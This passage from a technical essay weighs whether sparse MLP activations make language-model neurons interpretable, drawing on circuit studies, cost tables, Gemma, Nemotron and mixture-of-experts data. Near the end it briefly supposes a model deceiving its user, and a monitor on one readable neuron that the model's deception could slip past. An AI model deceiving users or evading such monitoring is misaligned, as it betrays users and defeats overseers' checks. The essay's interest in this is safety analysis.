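completeness = P("eat") without the circuit / P("eat") in the full model

A good circuit has faithfulness close to 1 and completeness, despite its name, close to 0. A circuit of eleven neurons scored 0.96 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness. Some of these neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to hunger or to a named character, and those in later layers promote verbs such as "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs like "spin" more likely.

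Over 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. The smallest had 3, the largest had 49, and one prompt did not reach 0.95 within 50 neurons. A small circuit can still leave out much of the computation behind a prediction. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but removing those three left "mirror" with 91% of its original probability, so the model clearly has other ways of predicting the word.

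The paper doesn't compare its circuits with circuits from dense models, and results from another group suggest that small circuits don't require sparse training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary SwiGLU model with about 459,000 neurons. Their main task was grammatical agreement, for example choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder units were no smaller.

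Earlier researchers underestimated neurons partly because they examined the MLP layer's output, whose coordinates have no special meaning, instead of the neurons inside the layer. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead. But the other 234 neurons remain largely unexplained, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably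 complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Comparing the twelve neurons in one model with the 100 to 200 in the other doesn't measure the effect of sparsity, since the models, tasks and tests all differ. Small circuits also don't show that neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that helps to name state capitals may do something unrelated on text about cooking, and a search limited to questions about capitals would not detect that.

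### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Another way to make models easier to interpret is to reduce the number of connections. In a weight-sparse model, most weights are permanently zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In the Sparse Transformer, only eight neurons are active at a time, but each one reads all 256 numbers in the token's vector and writes to all 256.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked what single weights do across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and checked whether this repaired most of the damage. They also checked that switching it on everywhere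 else did not. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule:

| Model | Tested on the text used to write the rule | Reliable on ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

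(The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match these figures.)

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to describe. But about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Without the fresh samples, 12% of Pythia's weights would also have seemed interpretable. GPUs can't easily exploit scattered zeros among the weights, so developers have little reason to train such models for speed.

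### What readable neurons cost

Sparse Transformer needed a very wide layer to make up for having so few active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues fitted this formula to the loss of their 35 models, where M is the number of neurons divided by 256:

L(M, K) = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. A layer with 8 active neurons must therefore be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina conclude that a moderate increase in width can make up for strong sparsity.

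The comparison with the dense model is less encouraging, because the sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss, which has 1,024. The factor of 2.3 is lower because it starts from 64 active neurons, which is already very sparse in a layer of this size. The formula is also only approximate. It gives a loss of 1.44 for the chosen model, but the actual loss was 1.47. By the same formula, making up that difference would take a layer 1.6 times as wide.

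With 256 numbers per token, the cost of one MLP layer is:

| Model | Weights | First matrix, operations per token | Second matrix, operations per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1,024 neurons | 0.52 million | 0.52 million | 0.52 million | 1.05 million |
| Sparse, 8 of 8,192 active | 4.19 million | 4.19 million | 0.004 million | 4.20 million |

The second matrix needs almost no computation, but the first stays dense. At equal quality, the sparse layer therefore needs four times as much arithmetic and eight times as many weights. Even for a single user, the computer has to load four times as many weights for each token. If the dense model skipped its own ReLU zeros, its efficiency advantage would be larger.

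A predictor could change this if it found the eight neurons with less than a quarter of the arithmetic that the first matrix needs. One that read only half of the token's vector, roughly as Spark Transformer's gate does, would still leave the sparse layer with twice the dense layer's arithmetic. Korznikov and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts models, which get much wider layers without a matching increase in computation, but those models choose neurons in large blocks rather than individually.

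Very wide layers with few active neurons also waste capacity, because many neurons die. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina kept resetting dead neurons during training, but 3.5% of the neurons in their chosen model were still dead at the end. With 16,384 neurons, 15.7% were dead when 16 were active and 22.9% when 8 were active. This is one reason the researchers did not choose the widest layer.

It's not clear whether readable neurons make a model worse, apart from requiring extra width. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, cites one study in which making neurons less monosemantic improved performance and another in which monosemanticity was associated with greater capacity. The survey treats the question as unsettled.

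### Chess as an answer key

Researchers can test neurons in a chess model without asking a language model to describe them, because the board position shows exactly what there is to represent. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained 8-layer models to predict the moves in written records of chess games. They then looked for the neuron that best detected each of a set of facts about the board, such as whether a certain piece stands on a certain square. The coverage score is the average F1 of these neurons, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

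Wider layers gave better coverage. With token vectors of 512 numbers, a layer 16 times as wide as the vector scored 0.53. A layer 4 times as wide scored 0.45, even with a sparse autoencoder that brought it to a similar total size. Part of the benefit from width may be luck, since a wider layer has more neurons to pick the best one from.

Limiting activity with ReLU or top-k usually improved coverage further, especially in larger models. But the most extreme sparsity was not always best, and Yang and colleagues had difficulty finding the right level. Perhaps a model with too few active neurons has to use one neuron for several facts to represent a whole position, though they did not test this.

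Their later comparison of models with the same number of active parameters is less favourable to ReLU. The second score in this table measures how well one can reconstruct the full board from the neurons.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, gated GELU | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Mixture of experts, GELU | 0.424 | 0.734 |
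| Mixture of experts, ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X, the paper's own design, uses ReLU experts and sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Replacing GELU experts with ReLU experts cut the number of active neurons per token from about 4,091 to about 166. This 25-fold reduction improved reconstruction but left coverage almost unchanged. In the dense models, switching to ReLU made both scores worse. ReLU sparsity therefore doesn't reliably make neurons more readable, even though it gives exact zeros. The gated model's low scores are also concerning because nearly all large models now use gates.

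Another experiment applied top-k to the token's vector itself. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models with vectors of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates and kept only 64 of them in all but the last two layers. Coordinates normally have no meaning of their own, but here some became associated with concepts like work, history or numbers, and increasing one of them steered the text towards its concept. Sometimes this made the text incoherent, as when increasing the "number" coordinate produced little more than a string of number words.

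In the largest model, the sparsity constraint raised perplexity from 9.3 to 11.6 and lowered the ARC-Easy score from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless say that the constraint does not materially degrade performance. They measured specialisation by how widely each coordinate's activity spreads over the vocabulary. The spread was much narrower in the sparse models than in the dense ones, but setting small values to zero narrows it even if the model has learned nothing different.

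### Why thresholding a finished model is different

CATS and similar methods don't change a trained model's weights, so each neuron still compares the input with the same key and adds the same value vector to the output. Apart from small changes to the inputs of later layers, each neuron responds to the same texts as before, except those that activated it weakly.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on texts about chemistry, 3 on texts about software and 0.3 on legal texts. A cutoff of 1 removes the response to legal texts, but the neuron still responds to both chemistry and software. If we know only that the neuron is active, we still can't tell which of the two topics the text is about.

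Thresholding leaves fewer neurons to examine for each token, but at 50% sparsity Llama-3.1-8B still has about 7,168 active neurons per layer, which is far too many to read. Thresholding may also hide a neuron's secondary meanings without removing their cause. SoLU, an activation function that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 to make neurons more interpretable, had a similar weakness. *Sparse Transformer* notes that SoLU's designers recognised that lower activity can mask a neuron's secondary meanings instead of eliminating them. In the chess test, SoLU had lower coverage than GELU, at 0.306 against 0.356.

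An experiment by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina gives an idea of how mixed the neurons in a dense layer can be. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's layers, which has 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was spread mostly over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron took most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. Its weights were roughly a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons that it had absorbed. A cutoff can't separate meanings that are mixed together in the weights. (A dense layer trained directly on text might mix its concepts differently from one trained to copy a sparse layer.)

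Training under a limit can prevent the mixing from developing, because the weights adapt to the limit. This is the most likely reason for Sparse Transformer's high score, but the limit of eight also removes weak activations, which may make any neuron easier to describe. The experiment did not test this effect separately. Applying the same limit to the trained dense model of equal width and rescoring its neurons would show how much of the improvement from 0.667 to 0.866 comes from removing weak activations alone.

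Relufication is probably more like thresholding than sparse training. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the further training hardly changed the pre-activations, and *Bug or Feature²* found that it hardly changed the weights. If the weights stay nearly the same, the neurons' meanings should too. Longer training with a penalty, as in ProSparse, has more opportunity to change those meanings.

### Concepts in combinations of neurons

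Even training under a strict limit on active neurons doesn't force a model to give every concept its own neuron. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, two of which are active at a time, and it has to represent 16 objects: circles, squares, triangles and stars, each in red, blue, green or yellow. The layer could use four neurons for the shapes and four for the colours, so that every neuron has an obvious meaning and a red circle activates "red" and "circle".

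It could also give each object an arbitrary pair of neurons, since eight neurons form 28 pairs. A neuron might then respond to red circles, green stars, yellow squares and blue triangles. Both codes are equally sparse, with each neuron responding to four objects on average, but the neurons in the first can be interpreted individually, while those in the second have to be interpreted in pairs.

Sparse Transformer could have used any of about 5 × 10²⁶ combinations of 8 neurons from 8,192, but its high score suggests that its neurons mostly work like the shape and colour neurons. This may be because similar inputs produce similar pre-activations, which makes an arbitrary code hard to learn. Still, a complete list of neuron descriptions could miss concepts that exist only in combinations, since even the list for the first code would not include "red circle".

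### Models built for speed

Sparse models designed for efficiency use very different numbers of neurons:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token in a sparse layer | Active per token in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 16,384 | 819 (5%), in 10 of 35 layers | about 418,000 |
| Spark Transformer | 13,824 | 1,106 (8%) | about 28,800 |
| Sakana and Nvidia, 2 billion parameters | 5,632 | 24 (0.43%) | about 910 |
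| Sakana and Nvidia, 0.5 billion parameters | 5,632 | 39 (0.69%) | about 310 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 (0.10%) | 40 |

Of these, only Sparse Transformer seems to have had its individual neurons tested for meaning. No such test appears to have been published for Gemma 3n, Spark Transformer, the models converted to ReLU or the ones trained with an L1 penalty. Cetin et al. examined which tokens activate many neurons in their models, and You et al. evaluated quality and speed, but neither group reports what any particular neuron responds to.

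Yang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to such a test on ordinary language, using a version of MoE-X trained on web text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 1,000 MoE-X neurons and used them to pick out the texts that activated each one. The smaller version of MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2, and the larger version did better. This shows that neurons in a ReLU model can be fairly readable outside children's stories and chess. But MoE-X also has experts and a router that favours low activity, so the result doesn't show how ReLU would affect readability in an ordinary MLP layer.

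The Sakana and Nvidia models look like the most promising candidates. They are nearly as sparse as Sparse Transformer and were trained with the L1 penalty from the first step, but they differ from it in two ways that could matter. First, their layers have gates, so a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign could mean something different. Arora and colleagues list every neuron in their Llama circuits with a plus or minus sign, apparently for this reason. Second, the L1 penalty applies to the total size of the activations and sets no fixed limit on how many neurons are active. Yang and colleagues tried such a penalty in their chess models, but it did little to reduce the number of active neurons and was hard to tune, so they left it out.

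Spark Transformer is much further from the tested range, with over a hundred times as many active neurons per layer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina have released all 35 of their models, including one with 64 of 1,024 neurons (6%) active, which is close to Spark Transformer's 8%. Scoring 100 of that model's neurons in the same way would be an easy first test of whether such moderate sparsity helps interpretability at all.

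## Whether efficiency will bring sparse, readable neurons to frontier models

If sparse models are cheaper to run, the most capable models might end up with readable neurons without anyone paying extra for interpretability. That hope depends on five premises:

1. The cost of serving a model shapes its architecture.
2. Skipping inactive neurons is a competitive way to cut that cost.
3. Developers will therefore choose high sparsity in most layers.
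4. That sparsity makes neurons readable.
5. Readable neurons explain enough of a model to matter for safety.

Companies with the strongest models disclose little about them. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a ranking of chatbots by blind human votes, as of 19 June 2026, with columns for each model's architecture and size. Both columns are blank for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The evidence here therefore comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. A closed developer could be using sparse neurons without outsiders knowing.

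### Serving cost and the number of active neurons

Nvidia's Nemotron models are strong evidence that serving cost shapes architecture. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia replaced most attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text. On long prompts, the larger models ran up to 3 times faster than comparable transformers. Nvidia later added mixture of experts, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives inference efficiency as the main design consideration.

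The two larger Nemotron 3 models use a variant called LatentMoE, which follows from a simple cost calculation. When a model processes tens to hundreds of tokens at a time, it spends most of its time loading expert weights. With thousands of tokens, sending them between the chips that hold the experts becomes the bottleneck. Let d be the length of the vector that an expert reads, m the number of neurons in an expert, and K the number of active experts per token. Then:

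- the weights in one expert matrix number d × m
- the data sent between chips is proportional to K × d
- the expressive power of the layer is roughly proportional to K × m

Cutting d to a quarter and quadrupling K leaves the traffic unchanged but quadruples K × m. LatentMoE does this by compressing each token's vector before it reaches the experts. In a test at 8 billion active parameters, Nvidia cut d from 4,096 to 1,024 and raised the number of active experts from 6 out of 128 to 22 out of 512. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 48.3 to 52.9, and the average score on code from 52.0 to 55.1. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model, which uses this design and has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

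K × m is the number of neurons in the active experts. Cost pressure thus led Nvidia to run 3.7 times as many neurons per token, each with fewer weights. The first premise holds, but lower cost doesn't necessarily mean fewer active neurons.

### From Gemma 3n to Gemma 4

Gemma 3n, which uses top-k in its first 10 layers, looked like a sign that developers were starting to adopt neuron sparsity. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, are its successors for phones.

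Gemma 4 doesn't have Gemma 3n's top-k layers. The Gemma 4 E4B configuration file that Google published on Hugging Face has no setting for activation sparsity, unlike the Gemma 3n configuration in Google's Gemma library. Sparsity isn't a built-in default either, because the implementation by Hugging Face (2026) takes several components from Gemma 3n but builds the MLP from the plain gated version in Gemma 3.

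Google kept some of Gemma 3n's other efficiency features. In both E4B models, exactly three-sevenths of the layers reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers. The MLP layers changed as follows, with the last three rows calculated from the configurations:

| | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 35 | 42 |
| Neurons per layer | 16,384 | 10,240 |
| Layers with top-k | 10 | 0 |
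| Active neurons per token, all layers | about 418,000 | about 430,000 |
| MLP multiplications per token, all neurons | 3.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| MLP multiplications per token, skipping zeros | 2.9 billion | 3.3 billion |

Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 activate almost the same number of neurons. Gemma 4 needs less MLP arithmetic than Gemma 3n if the program multiplies by zero activations, but more if it skips them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* doesn't mention activation sparsity in its account of the architecture, so Google's reason for the change is unknown.

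The same document does describe the methods that Google chose to make the models cheaper:

| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with training to prepare for it | E4B's weights shrink from 9.0 GB to 2.3 GB |
| Smaller attention cache | up to 37.5% less memory for layers that attend to the whole text |
| Speculative decoding with a built-in drafter | up to 3 times faster decoding |
| Mixture of experts, in one model | 3.8 of 26 billion parameters active |

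The speedup in the third row comes from the drafter's model card, Google DeepMind's *gemma-4-E4B-it-assistant*, which states that quality is exactly the same as with ordinary decoding. By comparison, top-k saved at most 18% of the MLP arithmetic in Gemma 3n E4B. Spark Transformer, with sparsity in every layer, decoded 1.64 times faster on a small CPU and lost 0.9% in quality.

Quantization also makes the whole model smaller, which matters on a phone. A model with sparse neurons still has to store every neuron, because the next token may need it. A developer could combine sparsity with the methods in the table, but the gains would not simply multiply. For example, speculative decoding checks several tokens at once, and together they activate more neurons than one token does.

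Google does use top-k in one part of Gemma 4. The drafters for E2B and E4B pick the most promising clusters of tokens and score only 4,096 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This reduces the computation needed for drafting but does not change the main model's neurons.

Skipping neurons can still speed up inference on a phone, so the second premise isn't false. But even with a single user, where skipping neurons works best, other methods save more and reduce quality less.

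### Nvidia's sparse layers

Nemotron-H-8B already has the high sparsity that the third premise predicts. *BitSparse* gives an average of 92.7% over its MLP layers, and at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text. About 1,560 of the 21,504 neurons in each layer are active for a typical token. That is a similar share to Spark Transformer's, and Nvidia got it by using squared ReLU, without top-k or a sparsity penalty.

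Nvidia doesn't appear to have chosen squared ReLU for efficiency. In its account of the architecture, *Nemotron-H* cites So and colleagues for the function but gives no reason for using it. It attributes the models' efficiency to Mamba layers, 8-bit training and pruning, which shrank the largest model from 56 to 47 billion parameters and made it 20% faster. Nvidia also used squared ReLU in the ordinary transformer that it trained for comparison. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports using the same function, with the same citation and no reason given.

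The sparsity is therefore probably a by-product. This is mildly encouraging, because developers can end up with sparse neurons without valuing them. But those developers would have no reason to keep them if another activation function scored slightly better.

### Mixture of experts as the rival form of sparsity

Developers of large models do choose sparsity, but mostly among experts. The ranking in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 13 open models, and 11 of them are mixtures of experts. The two dense ones are both Google's: Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B, which ranks far below the rest. These are some of the others:

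| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1,000 billion | 42 billion | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |

These models already skip around 95% of their parameters for each token, in blocks that GPUs can process efficiently in large batches, so neuron sparsity would save less.

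Expert sparsity has a price too, and Google's two largest Gemma 4 models give a rough idea of it. The MoE model uses about an eighth as many parameters per token as the dense one:

| Test | Dense, 31 billion | MoE, 26 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes (Elo rating) | 1451 | 1438 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 84.3 | 82.3 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 80.0 | 77.1 |
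| Retrieval from 128,000 tokens (MRCR) | 66.4 | 44.1 |
| Work in a command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 36.0 | 14.0 |

The MoE model is nearly as good as the dense model in chats and on exam questions, but much worse at finding details in long texts and at some tasks with many steps, though it matched the dense model on two of three customer-service tests. The models differ in total size, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of expert sparsity. But it suggests that developers accept uneven losses from sparsity when the savings are large enough. Neuron sparsity also caused uneven losses in the Sirius experiments, and its savings for a busy service are much smaller.

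Neuron sparsity could still be useful inside the experts. Adding more experts makes training unstable, because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, may send most tokens to only a few of them. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for savings among the neurons of each active expert. They changed vLLM to compute each expert's gate in full and then skip the up and down weights of neurons below a cutoff. The expert layers ran up to 2.5 times faster, and the whole model up to 1.2 times. The overall gain is modest, but a large service might want it because it needs no retraining.

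### Whether experts make neurons more readable

If frontier models are going to be mixtures of experts anyway, the fourth premise becomes a question about them. Yang and colleagues argue that MoE suits interpretability because an MoE layer is mathematically a very wide, sparse MLP. Its output is

y = ω₁V₁z₁ + ω₂V₂z₂ + … + ωₙVₙzₙ

where zⱼ holds the activations of expert j, Vⱼ is its output matrix, and the router sets the weight ωⱼ to zero for every expert that it doesn't choose. If we place all the experts' neurons side by side and multiply each activation by its expert's weight, we get one large layer in which most neurons are zero.

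They also cite Oldfield and colleagues and a different Park and colleagues, who had earlier observed that MoE models tend to be more monosemantic. Their own chess results are consistent with this. When both models used GELU, the MoE version scored better than the dense one on coverage and reconstruction.

The case against also comes from Yang and colleagues. Inside a chosen expert, nearly all neurons are active, so they can still have several unrelated meanings. The router also learns to improve predictions, which need not group tokens in a way that people would find meaningful. MoE-X tries to fix both problems with ReLU experts and a router that estimates how many neurons each expert would activate:

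active neurons ≈ m · Φ(μ / σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the expert's pre-activations. The router estimates both from averages over the expert's weights, without running the expert. Φ(μ / σ) is the probability that a pre-activation is positive, if pre-activations are normally distributed. The router picks the experts with the lowest estimates. Most of the improvement in board reconstruction came from ReLU, and the router added only about 0.01 to each score.

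The leading MoE models also activate many neurons for each token despite their high percentage sparsity, which makes them harder to interpret. According to Park and colleagues, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 has 512 experts per layer, with 1,024 neurons each, and runs 10 of them for each token. Treated as one wide layer, these experts have 524,288 neurons and are 98% sparse. But 10,240 neurons are active at once, compared with eight in the Sparse Transformer model with readable neurons. The 10,240 figure excludes the shared expert that processes every token.

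A neuron in such an expert may still be easier to describe than one in a dense layer, because it affects the output only for tokens that the router sends to that expert. Yang and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this is true of leading models, because their MoE-X experts use ReLU and have no gates.

### What readable neurons would and wouldn't explain

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from small models with far fewer active neurons than Spark Transformer or Nemotron-H. Imposing sparsity after training is even less likely to produce readable neurons, because it leaves the neurons' meanings largely unchanged.

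Even if the neurons were readable, the fifth premise would still be doubtful, because descriptions of single neurons leave much of a model's computation unexplained. In the circuit that Arora and colleagues found for naming state capitals, for example, the role of most neurons is still unclear. Efficient designs may also move more of the computation out of the MLP. In Nemotron-H-8B, 28 of the 52 layers are Mamba or attention layers, which descriptions of every MLP neuron would not cover.

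Developers might not need a complete explanation of a model for safety purposes, though. If one readable neuron reliably became active when the model was deceiving its user, they could monitor that neuron and ignore the rest. But the model could also represent deception in a combination of neurons or in attention, and developers could not tell from a list of readable neurons what was missing.

### Chips that support sparse activations

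Better hardware could make neuron sparsity more competitive. An N:M pattern keeps N of every M neighbouring numbers. Commercial chips natively support only the 2:4 pattern, and only in weights. In *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible N:M Activation Sparsity*, Alanova, Kazistova and colleagues (2026) argue that future chips should support patterns in activations too. They favour 8:16, which drops half of the numbers, as 2:4 does. It allows 12,870 ways to choose which of sixteen numbers to keep, compared with 6⁴ = 1,296 for four 2:4 blocks, so a chip is less often forced to drop a large activation because its neighbours are large too.

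They tested this in software on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, since no chip can yet run it at full speed. When they kept the largest activations, average scores on four short tasks fell by 9.7% with 2:4, 5.5% with 8:16 and 3.8% with no pattern. Subtracting a fixed typical value from the activations first, much as RoShift does with gate outputs, cut the loss for 8:16 to 0.6%. That average probably understates the loss, because Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with some kinds of sparsity than without.

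Performance fell much more on tasks that require written answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 44.6% to 31.6% even with the best correction. Alanova and colleagues put the typical loss at about 26% and say this is likely unacceptable for many uses.

Such chips would do little for readability, because all four patterns tested keep half of the numbers, and many of these are coordinates of the token's vector, as in TEAL. If chips made 50% sparsity fast, developers would have less reason to make models sparser than that. A chip that ran efficiently with only one neuron in 16 kept would help readability more.

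### Tolerance that grows with size

Larger models might tolerate so much sparsity that developers have a strong reason to use it. Park and colleagues extended the earlier measurements to eight MoE models. They raised sparsity inside the experts until the average score on five short benchmarks fell to 95% of its original value. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached this point at 26.5% sparsity, and the largest, Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion, at 90.8%.

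This supports the view of Szatkowski and colleagues that frontier models will tolerate more sparsity, but two things weaken the evidence. A 5% loss on multiple-choice questions could mean a much larger loss on long written answers, which Park and colleagues did not test. Their models also differ in more than size. The four largest all have shared experts, whose neurons matter more than those in the other experts, while three of the four smallest have none. When Park and colleagues left the shared expert dense, two of the large Qwen models needed under 2% of the neurons in their other active experts.

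Some of this tolerance may exist because the experts are too big. In one expert of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, 284 of the 512 neurons were never active on a sample of Wikipedia text at 95% sparsity. Park and colleagues point out that a developer could delete such neurons. About 11% of the remaining 228 would then be active for each token, compared with 5% of the original 512. Deletion would be risky if those neurons matter for code or other languages, but where it works, it makes the model smaller and the layer less sparse.

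### Devices and privacy

Demand for models on personal devices is the best commercial reason for neuron sparsity, because these devices run small batches. That reason could become stronger if people want to run models too large for a phone's memory, since each skipped neuron would then save a slow read from storage. An MoE model can also save such reads by leaving its inactive experts in storage. Gemma 4's MoE model is 16.2 GB after quantization but needs only 2.8 GB of that for each token.

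Privacy is a reason not to use neuron sparsity on shared computers. When a program skips neurons, the weights it loads depend on the text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who controls the host computer can use the pattern of memory accesses to reconstruct prompts and responses almost perfectly, even when the model runs in a virtual machine designed to keep them secret. A dense layer doesn't leak text this way because it loads the same weights for every token.

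The finding concerns private services that run on CPUs, with a separate virtual machine for each user. It matters less on a user's own phone, where no stranger controls the computer. In a large batch, many users' tokens would share the loaded weights, which should make the text harder to recover, although Jo and colleagues' setting does not include such batches. Providers could hide the pattern by loading extra weights, but that would reduce the savings.

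### How large an incentive readability would need

Cost pressure alone seems unlikely to produce readable neurons, but it might bring developers close enough for a small extra incentive to do the rest. Suppose a developer is choosing between two levels of sparsity. The sparser one is the better choice if

v · ΔR > ΔC

where ΔR is the gain in readability, v is how much the developer would pay for each unit of it, and ΔC is the extra cost, including any loss of quality. If the two levels cost almost the same, even a tiny v is enough, provided that ΔR isn't also close to zero.

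Spark Transformer has a range like this. Its gate has to process every neuron anyway, so the number of active neurons hardly affects the total arithmetic. The table applies the formula for its MLP layer to different levels:

| Share active | Active neurons | Millions of operations per token | Compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,382 | 38.2 | 30% |
| 8% | 1,106 | 36.2 | 28% |
| 5% | 691 | 33.3 | 26% |
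| 3% | 415 | 31.3 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 28.4 | 22% |

You et al. found that in short training runs, quality varied little between 5% and 10% of neurons active, and got worse at 3%. A developer could therefore choose 5% over 10% with little effect on quality, and save some arithmetic. Almost any interest in interpretability would be enough reason to do so. But 5% still leaves 691 active neurons per layer, which is a lot, and nobody knows whether they would be easier to interpret than the 1,382 active at 10%.

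Making Spark Transformer much sparser would take more computation, because the layer would have to be wider to make up for the lost neurons. A formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their small models implies that each halving of the active neurons requires a layer about 1.3 times as wide. Going from 691 active neurons to 346 would raise the arithmetic by about 19%. Going down to eight would require a layer nearly six times as wide, and its gate alone would need about 165 million operations, more than the 127 million of the dense layer. These are rough extrapolations from models trained on children's stories, but they suggest that developers with only a mild preference for readable neurons would not make Spark Transformer nearly as sparse as the models in which researchers have found them.

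The Sakana and Nvidia models offer a cheaper way to get sparse neurons. Their kernels are worthwhile only when fewer than about 2% of neurons are active, so a developer who adopted them for speed would get a few dozen active neurons per layer even without caring about interpretability. Interpretability would only have to matter enough for the developer to choose this design over others of similar cost, such as a dense model with better perplexity or an MoE model. ΔR can't yet be included in that comparison because nobody has published readability scores for these neurons. Scoring a few hundred of them would cost very little compared with training a model.
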